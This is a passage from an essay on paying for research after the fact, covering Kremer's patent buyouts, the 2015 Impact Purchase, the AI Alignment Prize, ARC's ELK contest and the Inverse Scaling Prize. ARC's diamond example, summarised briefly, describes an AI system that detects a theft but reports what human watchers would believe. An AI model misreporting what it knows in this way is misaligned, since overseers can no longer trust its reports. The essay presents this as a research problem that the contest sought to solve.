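Kremer's main historical example is the daguerreotype, an early photographic process. Louis Daguerre tried to sell the instructions to a single buyer for 200,000 francs, or to a few hundred subscribers for 1,000 francs each, but he couldn't find a buyer. François Arago, a politician and scientist, persuaded the French government to intervene. In July 1839 it gave Daguerre a pension of 6,000 francs a year and his partner 4,000, and made the process free to use everywhere except England. Within months, Daguerre's manual was available in a dozen languages, and others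 were soon improving the chemistry and the lenses.

Khan (2015), in *Inventing Prizes*, searched nineteenth-century patent records and found that Daguerre never held a French patent, so the government had none to buy. She sees the case as one of an inventor using political connections to get money from the state. Even on Kremer's account, there was no auction. The pensions would have taken twenty years to add up to Daguerre's original asking price, and nothing suggests that anyone calculated what photography was worth. The example does support Kremer's view that an invention that is free to use can spread quickly, though he admits that photography might have spread quickly anyway.

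In Kremer's other example, Eli Whitney, who was close to bankruptcy, sold South Carolina the rights to his cotton gin in 1802 for $50,000, a tiny fraction of the millions of dollars it generated. The next year the state stopped paying, sued to recover what it had already paid and had him arrested. The legislature reversed course in 1804. Kremer concludes that governments are more likely to cheat inventors than to overpay for useless inventions. He therefore lets inventors refuse the offer, but researchers who have already published can't withhold their work.

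### One markup for very different inventions

A fixed markup pays the same for any two inventions with the same private value, even if one is worth far more to society. Kremer cites a study that found a social return of 270% on research into CT scanners, far more than the private return. A markup of two would have badly underpaid those inventors, and would probably overpay for a drug that does little more than copy an existing one. Kremer accepts that the markup won't match each invention's social value, but thinks it will usually get closer than private value alone, which is all that inventors receive under the patent system.

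A government could instead pay inventors according to how many people use their inventions once they are free. Weyl and Tirole (2012), in *Market Power Screens Willingness-to-Pay*, explain why this can reward the wrong inventions. Suppose a million people would use program A for free, but none would pay more than $2 for it. Program B would have 100,000 free users, and the most any of them would pay is $100. If demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, A is worth $1 million to its users and B is worth $5 million. Yet a prize per user would pay A's inventor ten times as much as B's.

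Prices would show the difference, because a monopolist would earn $500,000 from A and $2.5 million from B. Paying twice those amounts, a markup of two, would match exactly what each program is worth to its users. If demand instead fell exponentially as the price rose, the right markup would be about 2.7. Counting benefits to other researchers would raise the right markup further.

Kremer's auction could therefore do better than counting users, but only if bidders can predict what users would pay. Weyl and Tirole assume that only the inventor knows this in advance, so somebody has to charge a price to find out. In their model, the best reward leads the inventor to charge something, but always less than the monopoly price. Lowering the price slightly from the monopoly level brings in more users and loses very little information. Raising it slightly from zero reveals something about what users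 would pay and drives away only people who hardly wanted the product.

They think medicines need less of this because clinical trials can show how much each patient benefits, while software companies often learn what a product is worth only by selling it. But even their model assumes that the ratio of social value to profit doesn't differ systematically between expensive products with few users and cheap ones with many.

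Another problem is that the government can overpay for inventions that depend on each other. Suppose two patents are worth $1 million each on their own and $10 million together. If bidders expect the government to make one of them free, they will bid about $9 million for the other. With a markup of two, the government pays $18 million for each, or $36 million for a pair with a social value of $20 million. This is the same double counting as when two donors each claimed all 15 units of good from a shared project. Kremer would buy such patents only as a set. That would be hard to do with safety papers, which often build on work by many other groups.

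In *Perfecting Patent Prizes*, the law professor Abramowicz found serious flaws in Kremer's scheme and the alternatives to it, and concluded that no perfect formula exists. He would let an agency award prizes at its discretion after a long delay, and let inventors sell their rights to future prizes in the meantime. He argues that this can be efficient even if the agency judges badly, as long as nobody can predict its biases. AI safety funders could copy much of this design, but many have well-known favourite topics, so their biases would be easy to predict.

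### What AI safety funders could use

Kremer says that his auction doesn't suit inventions that patents can't protect, or markets with too few bidders. Most safety research has both problems. When a paper is free online, a company gains no exclusive profit from buying it, so its private value is close to zero, and doubling that value still gives a price close to zero. Bidders might still pay for the credit, but Kremer's markup is an estimate of how social value compares with profit, and there is no reason to think it applies to credit.

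A researcher could keep a method secret and auction the exclusive right to use it. Companies would bid what they expected to earn from it, so they might pay a lot for a filter that stops a chatbot from insulting customers and nothing for a test that could show their own models to be deceptive. The random sale would also do harm, because one method in ten would go to a single company and no other developer could use it.

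For inventions that don't suit an auction, Kremer suggests paying an amount equal to the number of units sold after the buyout times an official estimate of the benefit per unit. A safety funder could count the AI models that use a method, but would still have to guess the benefit per model.

The random sale is probably more useful to safety funders than the rest of the proposal. Kremer concludes that, in general, bidders will reveal what they know even if there is only a small chance that the organiser will award the item. An organiser could replace the random sale with a random in-depth evaluation that settles bets. Kremer didn't propose this, and his analysis doesn't establish that it would work.

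Suppose she has 100 finished papers, and a thorough evaluation costs $15,000 per paper, or $1.5 million for all 100. She lets people trade contracts that pay $1 for every $100 of value that the evaluators assign to a paper. Someone who expects them to value it at $60,000 should pay up to $600 for a contract. After trading closes, she draws ten papers at random, spends $150,000 on evaluating them and settles their contracts. She cancels the trades on the other ninety and refunds the money. Traders have a reason to price every paper carefully because nobody knows which ones she will draw. She can then use the closing prices to decide what to pay each author.

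As in Kremer's auction, a one-in-ten chance of settlement cuts the expected profit from careful reading to a tenth, so the organiser might have to allow larger bets or subsidise the trading. Authors could also manipulate the prices. If an author buys 50 contracts at $700 and the evaluators value her paper at $60,000, she loses $5,000 if the organiser draws it, or $500 on average. But a closing price of $700 instead of $600 raises the payment she receives by $10,000. Other traders could profit by selling to her until the price fell again, if enough of them were paying attention. The organiser could also evaluate any paper with a suspicious price, much as Kremer's officials would sell the patent to a bidder they suspected of bluffing.

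Even if traders bid honestly, prices would predict only what the evaluators will conclude. A trader who is convinced that RLHF research did harm, but expects the evaluators to praise it, would still have a financial reason to buy the contracts.

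## The Impact Purchase of 2015

In The Impact Purchase, Paul Christiano and Katja Grace had the owners of finished projects compete for one small budget, whereas Kremer wanted rival buyers to bid for one invention. Grace ran AI Impacts, a project that studies how AI is likely to develop. In *$10k of Experimental EA Funding*, Christiano and Grace (2015) promised to spend $10,000, in ten rounds of $1,000, on completed projects with a significant long-term benefit for humanity. They advertised the offer to effective altruists (EAs), people who try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money.

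The experiment put real prices on finished work, though none of the purchases in the first three rounds was AI safety research. One buyer tried to value a thesis close to that field.

### Certificates of impact

The organisers bought certificates of impact, which Christiano (2014) had proposed in *Certificates of impact*. Under this scheme, anyone who does something good can declare that she owns a certificate for it and then sell it, whole or in pieces. People who use the system treat owning the certificate as equivalent to having done the deed, so a funder should be indifferent between spending $100 on a good deed herself and paying $100 for somebody else's certificate for it. A certificate counts only if the people who did the work issued it and no other certificate exists for the same work.

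If nobody ever sells a certificate, the scheme changes nothing. A funder can buy a certificate in advance, which is in effect a grant, or afterwards, which is something like a prize. She can also buy part of it at a discount to get the project started and more once the results are in. Christiano especially liked the idea that a research group could hire researchers in exchange for some of their certificates and later sell these to funding agencies, which would no longer have to predict how research will turn out.

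He also expected certificates to make people settle who was responsible for what, because a team that shares one certificate has to divide it. A funder can also buy a certificate at a bargain without worrying that it might suit another funder better, because she can resell it.

Christiano worked out that if everyone who cared about a cause used certificates, the price per unit of benefit would equal the cost of producing one more unit. Anyone who could produce it for less would do so and sell the certificates, and anyone who was spending more would save money by buying them. Suppose the cheapest remaining way to prevent a case of malaria costs $50. A certificate for 200 prevented cases would then sell for about $10,000, whether the project had cost $1,000 or $9,000, and however much the patients valued their health. So even in an ideal market, a certificate's price would reflect only the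 cost of getting the same benefit elsewhere, which could be far less than the benefit is worth.

If the project cost $1,000, its owner makes $9,000. Christiano saw this as a real problem, because the money comes from people who care about malaria, and some of it rewards work that would have happened anyway. He guessed that so many cheap opportunities go unused that getting people to take them was more important. A reader of *Final Round of the Impact Purchase* (2015) argued that a scheme that makes projects 10% more likely should pay only 10% of their value. The reply was "I disagree with your use of 'should.'"

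Another objection is that a certificate's price has no basis. A share in a company is worth something because the company will eventually make profits, but a certificate never pays its owner anything. Christiano replied in the comments on *Certificates of impact* that funders give certificates value by trying to acquire them. If the National Science Foundation bought finished research instead of funding proposals, investors would buy certificates expecting to sell them to the foundation.

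A later commenter worried that speculators would just guess what other speculators were going to pay. He suggested that each new buyer refund the previous one and pay the creator any increase, so that the price could only go up. Another commenter objected that such a price cannot reflect bad news. If a project is equally likely to be worth $0 or $2, it might sell for $1, and the price would stay there even after everyone learned the project was worthless.

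### The price of undoing a project

Each seller had to name the smallest sum she would accept to undo her project's humanitarian impact. The organisers wanted prices that covered the full cost of good work, which ordinary payments for charitable projects often don't. For example, a blogger might value the time she spends on a post at $1,000 and be willing to pay $800 for its good effects, so she would write it for a $200 grant. But if she plans to sell the certificate, and so give up her claim to those effects, she needs the full $1,000.

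Once she has written the post, she can't get her time back, and her honest asking price is $800, though it could be lower. Christiano and Grace (2015) told sellers in *Certificates of impact* to consider how much they would want for doing something else with an equally large impact. If the blogger could do as much good again for $500, she should accept $500.

Nobody had to undo the work they sold, so a seller who didn't care about the credit could ask for $1. Ben Kuhn, who sold half of a blog post in the first round, said he would still ask for more because he could sell the post only once and someone else might pay more for it later. He thought the organisers were mainly paying to encourage him to do more work they would like, and that their claim to the post served to stop him from selling more than 100% of it. He admitted that with so few buyers there was probably "some free money to be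 had."

Sellers could also ask for too much. People tend to work on things they are unusually optimistic about, so Christiano and Grace expected few trades among people who were all doing charitable work. An AI safety researcher who believes her paper may help prevent a catastrophe might honestly refuse to undo its effects for any sum a private donor could offer.

### How the reverse auction worked

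In a reverse auction, sellers compete and the buyer chooses among their asking prices. Christiano and Grace (2015) describe theirs in *The (reverse) auction*. They first have to estimate each project's impact. Then they start with a very high price per unit of impact and lower it until the purchases fit the budget.

A simplified example shows the steps. Four sellers each offer 10% of a project, and the organisers have $1,000.

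| Seller | Estimated impact of the whole project | Asking price for the whole project | Asking price per unit | Units on offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 6,000 units | $3,000 | $0.50 | 600 |
| Bill | 4,000 units | $3,200 | $0.80 | 400 |
| Carol | 5,000 units | $7,500 | $1.50 | 500 |
| Dan | 2,000 units | $6,000 | $3.00 | 200 |

At $4 per unit, all four would sell, and the 1,700 units would cost $6,800. As the organisers lower the price, Dan drops out below $3 and Carol below $1.50. Ana and Bill are left with 1,000 units between them, which cost exactly $1,000 at $1 per unit. Ana receives $600 and Bill $400. Those payments imply values of $6,000 and $4,000 for their whole projects, which is more than either asked for.

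As in Vickrey's auction, a seller's asking price determines whether she sells but can't improve the price she gets. If Ana raises her asking price to $5,000, she still receives $600. If she raises it to $7,000, she drops out when the price falls below about $1.17 and sells nothing. Carol could win by pretending that she would accept $3,000, but Bill would then drop out at $0.80, ending the auction, and Carol would receive $400 for a tenth of a project when that tenth is worth $750 to her.

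The last case leaves $120 of the budget unspent. The organisers designed their actual auction to use the whole budget and to smooth out price changes between rounds with many applicants and rounds with few.

The price in such an auction depends heavily on the budget. With $1,300 instead of $1,000, the same two sellers would win at $1.30 per unit, and Ana's project would appear to be worth $7,800. Only the relative sizes of the impact estimates matter. If the organisers doubled all four estimates, the price per unit would halve and everyone would receive the same money. But if they overestimated only Ana's project by 50%, Bill would sell nothing and Ana would receive $720.

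### When an honest asking price is a mistake

The argument for honesty assumes that each seller has a fixed share to sell and one chance to sell it. The organisers let sellers choose how much to offer, as long as it was less than half, so a seller could gain by offering less while still asking an honest price. In the simplified auction, Bill asks an honest price and gains $80 by selling 10% of his project, receiving $400 for a share he values at $320. If he offers only 5% at the same asking price, there are fewer units to buy and the price rises to $1.25. He then gains $90, receiving $250 for a share he values at $160.

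Sellers also knew there would be more rounds and the organisers would publish the prices. The organisers noted in the comments on *Final Round of the Impact Purchase* that selling at a low price can therefore be worse than not selling. Suppose another buyer would have paid Bill $800 next month for a tenth of his project, but offers only $400 after seeing this month's price. Bill would have done better to ask too much this month and sell nothing.

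In the same comments, a reader suggested that having more buyers would make honesty safer, as in the stock market. The organisers agreed that competition generally improves incentives, but said that it quickly destroys the exact guarantee of a second-price auction. They could partly fix this by restricting buyers, for instance by forbidding anyone who has made an offer from later making a lower one for the same item. Each such rule would make buying less attractive in a market that was already thin.

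### What the buyers paid

Eight people or groups applied in the first round, and twelve had applied by the second deadline. In the third round, the organisers let other people buy too, and two did: Owen Cotton-Barratt and someone who posts as Larks.

They bought shares in Kuhn's review of whether donation matching works, Oliver Habryka's organisation of parties to mark the end of the online novel *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, and Ryan Carey and Brayden McLean's founding of EA Melbourne, a local group. Dividing each payment by the share it bought gives a price for the whole project. The organisers measured impact in extra donations to EA causes, and the last column gives their estimates of how much each project would produce.

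| Round | Buyer | Share | Payment | Price of the whole project | Estimated donations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Organisers | 1/2 of Kuhn's post | $600 | $1,200 | $600 |
| 1 | Organisers | 3% of the parties | $400 | $13,300 | $5,000 |
| 2 | Organisers | 1/70 of EA Melbourne | $1,000 | $70,000 | $70,000 |
| 3 | Organisers | 1/70 of EA Melbourne | $1,700 | $119,000 | $70,000 |
| 3 | Cotton-Barratt | 0.4% of EA Melbourne | $200 | $50,000 | $70,000 |
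| 3 | Cotton-Barratt | 1/3 of Kuhn's post | $400 | $1,200 | $600 |
| 3 | Larks | 9.9% of the parties | $1,000 | $10,100 | $5,000 |

The organisers' price for EA Melbourne rose by 70% between the second and third rounds, although their estimate of its impact stayed the same. Their budget had also risen by 70%, from the usual $1,000 to $1,700, because they had resold part of Kuhn's post to Cotton-Barratt for $400 and their share of the parties to Larks for $300. They spent all of it on another 1/70 of the group. The auction would produce this price rise if the sellers offered the same share both times, just as Ana's project became more expensive when the budget grew. Someone who saw only the two prices might have concluded that EA Melbourne had become much more successful in a month.

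In the same round, Cotton-Barratt paid less than half as much as the organisers for an equal share of the group. His 0.4% is probably rounded, but a true share anywhere from 0.35% to 0.45% would put his valuation of the whole group between $44,000 and $57,000. Carey and McLean sold to both him and the organisers, so their minimum was presumably no higher than his price. At that price, the organisers' $1,700 would have bought 3.4% of the group instead of 1.4%.

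Cotton-Barratt bought into Kuhn's post at the same price the organisers had paid. This is weak support for the $1,200 figure, because he bought from the organisers after they had published their price and their reasons. Larks paid about a quarter less for the parties than the organisers had, so the organisers lost $100 on the share they resold.

Kuhn wrote that the organisers had paid almost double what the same impact would have cost through charities recommended by GiveWell, a charity evaluator. His comparison seems to treat a dollar of extra EA donations as equal to a dollar given to one of those charities. The organisers later said that they would value a dollar given to GiveDirectly, which hands out cash to poor people, at no more than 20 cents of EA donations. By that measure, they paid $2 for each dollar of EA donations credited to Kuhn's post, less than half of the $5 or more that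 the same impact would have cost through GiveDirectly.

Three rounds therefore produced seven prices for three projects. By December, the organisers had completed five rounds and spent $5,000. Christiano and Grace (2015), in *Rounds 1 – 5*, mention translation among the work they bought. The table includes no translations, so the organisers probably bought one in round four or five.

### Where the estimates came from

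The organisers called their evaluations very rough and published the reasoning. They estimated that donation-matching drives run by EA and related groups moved about $500,000 a year, and that a complete understanding of matching would improve the results by about $6,000 a year. They judged that Kuhn's review provided about a thirtieth of that understanding and would be useful for three years, which made it worth $600. They later wrote that three years was probably too short; using six years would have doubled the value to $1,200.

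For the parties, they multiplied 1,300 guests by $15 in future donations per guest. They gave Habryka a quarter of the credit because they thought central organisation had doubled the size of the event, and that half of the credit for the increase belonged to local organisers and others. The result was $4,875, which they rounded up to $5,000.

EA Melbourne was harder to value. The organisers valued the city's whole EA community at about $100,000 a year for at least five years. After a few conversations, they had only "a vague intuitive feeling" for how much of this was due to the formal group, and they settled on 10%. That gives $50,000 over five years, and their final estimate was $70,000. Choosing 5% or 20% instead would have halved or doubled the estimate.

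The organisers sometimes didn't believe their own estimates. For example, one applicant had run a 90-minute computer science session for 25 young children. The organisers imagined two million such sessions, enough to reach every American child in one school year about ten times, and guessed that these would do 1/100,000 as much good as $1 trillion of well-targeted science funding. This valued each session at $5.

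The sums at stake were too small to justify much more effort on evaluation. The organisers found it hard to make evaluations that were both quick enough to be worthwhile and meaningfully accurate. If they had spent two hours on each of five projects and valued their time at $50 an hour, evaluation would have cost half as much as the purchases.

Rough estimates also affect which projects win. An organiser who picks the deal that looks best out of twelve will tend to pick one whose impact she has overestimated, for the same reason that oil companies tend to win the tracts they overvalue. The truthful auction gave sellers a reason to be honest about their asking prices, but it couldn't correct the buyers' estimates of impact.

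### Shared work, paid work and AI safety

At first, the organisers refused joint projects unless participants had agreed how to divide responsibility. A reader of *$10k of Experimental EA Funding* pointed out the risk of double counting. Several people had probably each kept Harvard's student EA group going at some point, and each could claim credit for everything the group did afterwards.

The organisers replied that they could take the contributions in order and discount the early ones by the chance that the project would have failed. If a group has a 50% chance of collapsing after its first year, its founder gets half the credit and the person who then saves it gets the other half. The shares add up to the full credit, as Shapley values do, but they depend on the order in which people contributed.

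In the second round, the organizers let people sell their part of a joint project, usually at a low price. For example, they might pay $10 for a whole cake, but only $2 to the person who provided the ingredients or $3 to the one who baked it, because they didn't know how to divide the rest of the credit. A group could still sell its whole project if all the members agreed on what to do with the money.

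They also said they probably wouldn't buy work that someone had already been paid to do. People often take charitable jobs partly for the good they can do, so neither the employer nor the employee could sell the certificate alone unless the two had agreed otherwise beforehand.

In *What we'll fund*, Christiano and Grace (2015) listed research on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival such as advanced AI, among their examples of eligible work. But many safety researchers work in teams and for a salary, so the rules would have excluded or discounted much of the field. The organisers also mostly avoided projects whose benefits had not yet appeared. In *Impact evaluations*, Christiano and Grace (2015) said they would be relatively pessimistic about anything they could not observe. They meant this as a rule of procedure, not a claim that unobserved benefits were actually smaller,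 but it still lowers the price of research whose main benefit is preventing accidents.

They were similarly cautious about EA Madison, another local group. They valued it at $1,000 but expected their valuation to rise, on average, as the results became easier to see. Such an expected rise gives a seller good reason to wait, but a researcher who needs the money now would have to accept the lower price.

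### Valuing a thesis by its replacement cost

The submission closest to AI safety was a chapter of Joao Fabiano's doctoral thesis on moral enhancement and the complexity of human values. The organisers were sceptical of its content and thought they were very unlikely to value it more than its author did, so they did not estimate its value in detail.

Larks disagreed and thought the chapter was quite valuable. Larks estimated its value from how long the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI safety, would take to produce something similar, how valuable the chapter was compared with MIRI's usual output, and what MIRI pays to hire researchers. For example, if MIRI would need six months from someone who costs $100,000 a year, and the chapter is half as valuable as what MIRI usually produces in that time, the estimate is $25,000. Larks then reduced the estimate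 significantly because the work was a doctoral thesis, but was unsure how to think about this. One possible reason for the discount is that a student has to write a thesis anyway.

Valuing work by its replacement cost is much easier than estimating how much it reduces the risk of a catastrophe, and it gives a funder who already supports MIRI a sensible limit on what to pay. She shouldn't pay $40,000 for something she could get from MIRI for $25,000. But the method assumes that MIRI's research is worth what it costs. If that research turned out to be useless, the chapter would still be valued at $25,000.

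Larks didn't buy any of the thesis chapter because the parties seemed a better deal. Larks's valuation exceeded the seller's by more for the parties. The chapter therefore has no price, even though one of the three buyers thought well of it and was willing to bid "non-trivial amounts" for academic work on existential risk.

### Giving up on truthful prices

In December, the organisers set out to spend the remaining $5,000 in a single round, with a deadline four days after the announcement. Sellers only had to describe their project in one sentence and name a price, though they could also add a link. The organisers or other buyers could accept, decline or make a counteroffer, and the seller could still back out.

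By the final round, the organisers had stopped trying to reward honesty. *Final Round of the Impact Purchase* explains that a truthful auction had made the process much more expensive for everyone, and that its incentives would never be "perfect or even great" with several buyers and repeated sales. The organisers recommended that sellers submit blog posts freely and ask for high prices, as long as a refusal wouldn't offend them.

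The December round gave sellers an incentive to ask for more than they would accept. A blogger who would have settled for $500 might reasonably have opened at $2,000, and a sale at $1,200 would mostly have reflected how well the two sides haggled. Governments that pay landowners for conservation often create a similar incentive by running auctions in which each winner receives their asking price. Sellers in these auctions tend to raise their prices until they stop winning, so the same budget pays for less conservation.

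The final $5,000 of purchases are harder to identify than the earlier ones, and may or may not have included AI safety work. In *Minimum viable impact purchases*, Hoffman (2016) suggested that a benefactor could buy just the "funder's share" of the credit, as a patron does, and leave the rest to the person who did the work. A seller would no longer have to imagine undoing her project, but she and the buyer would have to agree on how much of the credit belongs to a funder who pays after the work is finished.

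## Judged prizes and bounties for alignment research

Two years after the last round of The Impact Purchase, Christiano funded the AI Alignment Prize, a contest for ideas about alignment, the part of AI safety that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. He and his co-organisers, Zvi Mowshowitz and Vladimir Slepnev, announced the total prize money in advance and divided it among the entries they liked best, so nobody had to negotiate a price.

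### Four rounds of the AI Alignment Prize

The first round went better than the organisers expected. Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano (2018) received over 40 entries and raised the total prize money from $5,000 to $15,000. Scott Garrabrant won the first prize of $5,000 for *Goodhart Taxonomy*, a post on what can go wrong when someone optimises a stand-in for a goal. Five other people won $2,000 each.

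| Round | Open for entries | Entries | Planned purse | Paid | Prizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | November–December 2017 | Over 40 | $5,000 | $15,000 | 6 |
| 2 | January–April 2018 | 37 | $10,000 | $15,000 | 5 |
| 3 | April–June 2018 | From 12 participants | $10,000 | $10,000 | 2 |
| 4 | July–December 2018 | 10 | $10,000 | $20,000 | 4 |

The four rounds paid $60,000 in total. (A later summary, *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize*, gives $50,000, but its own figures for the individual rounds also add up to $60,000.)

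The drop in entries is partly due to changes in how they were counted and limited. For the third round, Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018) counted participants instead of entries, and for the fourth they allowed each person only one entry. But they also thought interest was falling. They wondered whether two and a half months was too short, so they kept the fourth round open for five and a half, but received only ten entries.

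The organisers then ended the prize because participation had slowed from round to round. One of them said it wasn't fun to work on a project without growth and he had no good ideas for reviving it. He considered the prize a good use of money, but it took up a lot of the organisers' time.

Participants had their own explanations. One thought the first round had led about thirty people to try alignment research, but that they became discouraged because the winning entries looked more polished than anything they could hope to write. Another stopped considering the prize because most winners seemed to be people who would have done the work anyway. The organiser suspected that the novelty had worn off.

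One reader objected that the decline should have stopped by itself. If fewer people enter, each has a better chance of winning, which gives others a reason to enter.

### How rivals affect effort

A contest model that the economist Gordon Tullock introduced in 1980 supports this objection. In its simplest form, entrants compete for one prize, and each entrant's chance of winning equals her share of the total effort. If the prize is *V* and she puts in *x* dollars' worth of work while her rivals together put in *Y* dollars' worth, her expected profit is *Vx*/(*x* + *Y*) − *x*.

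She should keep working until another dollar of effort adds only a dollar to her expected winnings. That happens when *VY*/(*x* + *Y*)² = 1. If there are *n* identical entrants, *Y* is (*n* − 1)*x*, and each of them spends

*V*(*n* − 1)/*n*².

In the model, each of 40 entrants competing for a $5,000 prize puts in about $122 of effort, or two to three hours for someone who values her time at $50 an hour. With ten entrants, each puts in $450, or nine hours. Total effort hardly changes, at $4,875 for 40 entrants and $4,500 for ten, so a funder who wants an idea that takes a full day to work out would prefer the smaller contest. *Success functions in large contests* (2024) notes that the size of the prize doesn't affect the ratio of total effort to prize money in this version of the model. If the cost of effort rises faster than effort does, the ratio can depend on the prize, and entrants may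 together spend more than they can win.

The model also predicts how many people will enter. Each entrant's expected profit is *V*/*n*², which for a $5,000 prize is $50 with ten entrants and about $3 with forty. Suppose that reading the rules and submitting an entry takes $50 worth of time. Ten people would enter the $5,000 contest, and an eleventh would stay out because her expected profit of $41 would not cover that time. With a $50,000 prize, 31 people would enter and each would spend about $1,560 on the work itself. Multiplying the prize by ten would roughly triple both the number of entries and the effort put into each one.

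The organiser agreed that more money might bring more entries, but expected most of them to be bad. He thought people would enter for prestige rather than for a chance at $5,000, and that a contest loses prestige as it shrinks. If so, each person who drops out makes the contest less attractive to everyone else, and entries can keep falling.

Kudymowa, Tsai and Hird (2022), in *How effective are prizes at spurring innovation?*, also concluded that prestige is a stronger incentive than money, though they found little empirical evidence that prizes affect innovation. Their review focused on large prizes, and one of them wrote in the comments that they could imagine money mattering more in small, unglamorous contests.

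Making the entrants unequal adds discouragement to the model. If two equally good researchers compete for $5,000, each spends $1,250. If one of them gets four times as much done per dollar, she wins 80% of the time and each spends only $800. The weaker researcher sees less point in trying, and the stronger one doesn't need to try as hard. *Two-Stage Asymmetric Tullock Contests with Cost Shifters and Endogenous Continuation Decision* (2025) applies Tullock's model to athletes. It assumes costs that rise more steeply with effort, but its formulas also imply that closely matched rivals try hardest.

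### Entrants who care about the research

The model's biggest omission is that many entrants care about alignment and enjoy working on it. Suppose each of the 40 entrants gets 80 cents of satisfaction from every dollar's worth of research time, whether or not she wins. Her net cost is then 20 cents per dollar, and she puts in about $610 worth of time instead of $122. Someone who gets more than a dollar of satisfaction per dollar's worth of time would do the research without any prize.

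Alexander Turner won $2,500 in the third round for two posts about limiting the side effects of AI systems. He recalled spending about 13 hours on the second post. He had worked on the first for five to ten hours a week, on and off, for a few months. Even if that came to only 50 hours, the two posts took him 63. For a $7,500 prize, the largest in that round, the model predicts that each of the 12 participants would do about $573 worth of work, which values Turner's 63 hours at about $9 each. But he also used the first post for an application and a statistics project, and he thought about the topic for fun.

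The model also leaves out feedback and recognition. One reader of the announcement by Mowshowitz and colleagues said the prize had spurred them to put some effort into alignment, but was confident that the money wasn't the reason. The reader guessed that the prize had motivated them by showing that serious researchers wanted ideas from amateurs.

The prize probably caused some of the work it paid for. Garrabrant said that *Goodhart Taxonomy* had been in his drafts for months, about 20% written, and that he probably wouldn't have finished it otherwise. Vanessa Kosoy, who won first prize in the third round for an essay on her research agenda, thought she probably wouldn't have written it without the prize, or would have written it much later.

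In the second round of the AI Alignment Prize, first prize went to a 67-page paper by Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter that was already in progress. A reader of *Announcement AI alignment prize round 2 winners and next* (Mowshowitz and Slepnev, 2018) saw no point in rewarding it if the aim was to produce research that wouldn't otherwise exist. Christiano replied that he wanted people who do good alignment research to have plenty of money. He could save some money by paying only for work that the prize had caused, but every winner would then have to make it look as though they might not have done the work without the prize.

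Christiano's position is closer to retroactive funding, since he wanted to pay for quality. Even so, the individual prizes are a poor measure of how good each entry was. In the first round, Kosoy and John Maxwell each received $2,000. The organisers called the kind of result Kosoy had proved "obviously important", but wrote that they weren't fans of Maxwell's overall proposal, though they found the ideas behind it intriguing.

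The increases in the purse are probably better evidence of value. The organisers had promised $35,000 over the four rounds and, after reading the entries, paid another $25,000, none of it in the third round. They didn't have to pay the extra money, so it was in effect a retroactive payment for work they thought deserved it.

### Paying everyone who clears a bar

After the fourth round, a reader suggested paying for any alignment research that was good enough, instead of ranking entries at fixed intervals. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Christiano founded, used a similar rule in its 2022 contest on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). ELK is the problem of getting an AI system to report honestly what it knows.

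In ARC's main example, an AI system guards a diamond. A thief steals it and puts a screen in front of the camera that shows the diamond still in place. The system may have detected that the diamond is gone, but if its developers train it on answers from people who watch the video, it may learn to report what those people would believe. ARC wanted a training method that would make the system report the theft.

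*Prizes for ELK proposals*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), offered money for methods of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). ARC had already thought of several methods and found a counterexample to each, meaning a situation in which the method would fail. It offered $5,000 for any proposal that survived all the known counterexamples, even if ARC could break it with a new one. A proposal that ARC had not considered could win $50,000 if it seemed promising enough or took a new idea to break.

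Under such a rule, entrants don't have to outdo each other. Someone with a 40% chance of clearing the bar for a $5,000 prize has an expected payout of $2,000, whether ten people enter or two hundred. Entering early still helped, because if several people sent in similar ideas, ARC could publish the idea with a new counterexample that later entries also had to survive. A proposal that would have won $5,000 before ARC published the counterexample could win nothing afterward.

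In the first round of its ELK contest, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people. ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* lists seven awards totaling $70,000, the largest of which was $20,000. ARC would also have awarded $15,000 to Holden Karnofsky, but he was ineligible because he sat on its board.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) received 197 proposals in total. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. That is about $1,390 per proposal, compared with at most $375 per entry in the first round of the AI Alignment Prize. The larger sums may have attracted more people, but ARC also gave them a much more specific problem to work on.

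ARC warned that not winning "isn't a consistent signal about the value of a proposal." Many interesting submissions failed to meet the condition for a prize. The judges also admitted that their standards had differed slightly between the two halves of the contest, and that they had no time to correct mistakes. One entrant argued in the comments that ARC's counterexample didn't apply to their proposal. A member of ARC replied that he had misremembered the proposal and might have misunderstood it, but gave a different reason why it would fail.

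The prizes are also hard to interpret as a measure of the winning work's value, because ARC had already considered most of the approaches submitted. One of its main aims was to support people while they learned the problem well enough to contribute, so part of each $5,000 prize paid for training a possible future colleague. No one received the $50,000 prize.

ARC also retroactively paid four people $5,000, $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000 for proposals they had made before the contest. These payments probably show more about ARC's opinion of the proposals than identical $5,000 prizes would, because ARC chose each amount separately.

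### Prizes that nobody won

Judges can be more consistent when they can test the entries. In the Inverse Scaling Prize of 2022, entrants looked for tasks on which larger language models (AI systems trained to predict text) perform worse than smaller ones. In one winning task, the model has to write a quote that begins "Absence makes the heart grow" and ends with "heavy". Larger models are more likely to end it with the familiar "fonder" instead.

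*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes how the organisers checked submissions. They ran each task on several series of models, including some private ones from Anthropic and DeepMind, so that entrants couldn't win by exploiting the quirks of one series. For the winning tasks, paid workers also answered a sample of questions to confirm that the answer keys were right.

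The organisers of the Inverse Scaling Prize offered $250,000 in all, split into a grand prize of $100,000, five second prizes of $20,000 and ten third prizes of $5,000. They received 99 submissions over two rounds and awarded 11 third prizes, one more than planned, worth $55,000 at the stated amounts. They awarded no second prizes and no grand prize. Many tasks showed inverse scaling, with larger models performing worse, but McKenzie and colleagues found that they didn't sufficiently demonstrate the real-world consequences of failure. *Inverse Scaling Prize second round winners* adds that none revealed the kind of robust, major long-term problem that would have deserved the grand prize.

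No entry met the organisers' criteria for the unclaimed prizes, but that doesn't show what the winning entries were worth. The 11 winners differed in quality. Larger models did clearly worse on the quote task across different types of model, while results on a task with repetitive algebra questions were very mixed, yet both tasks won third prizes.

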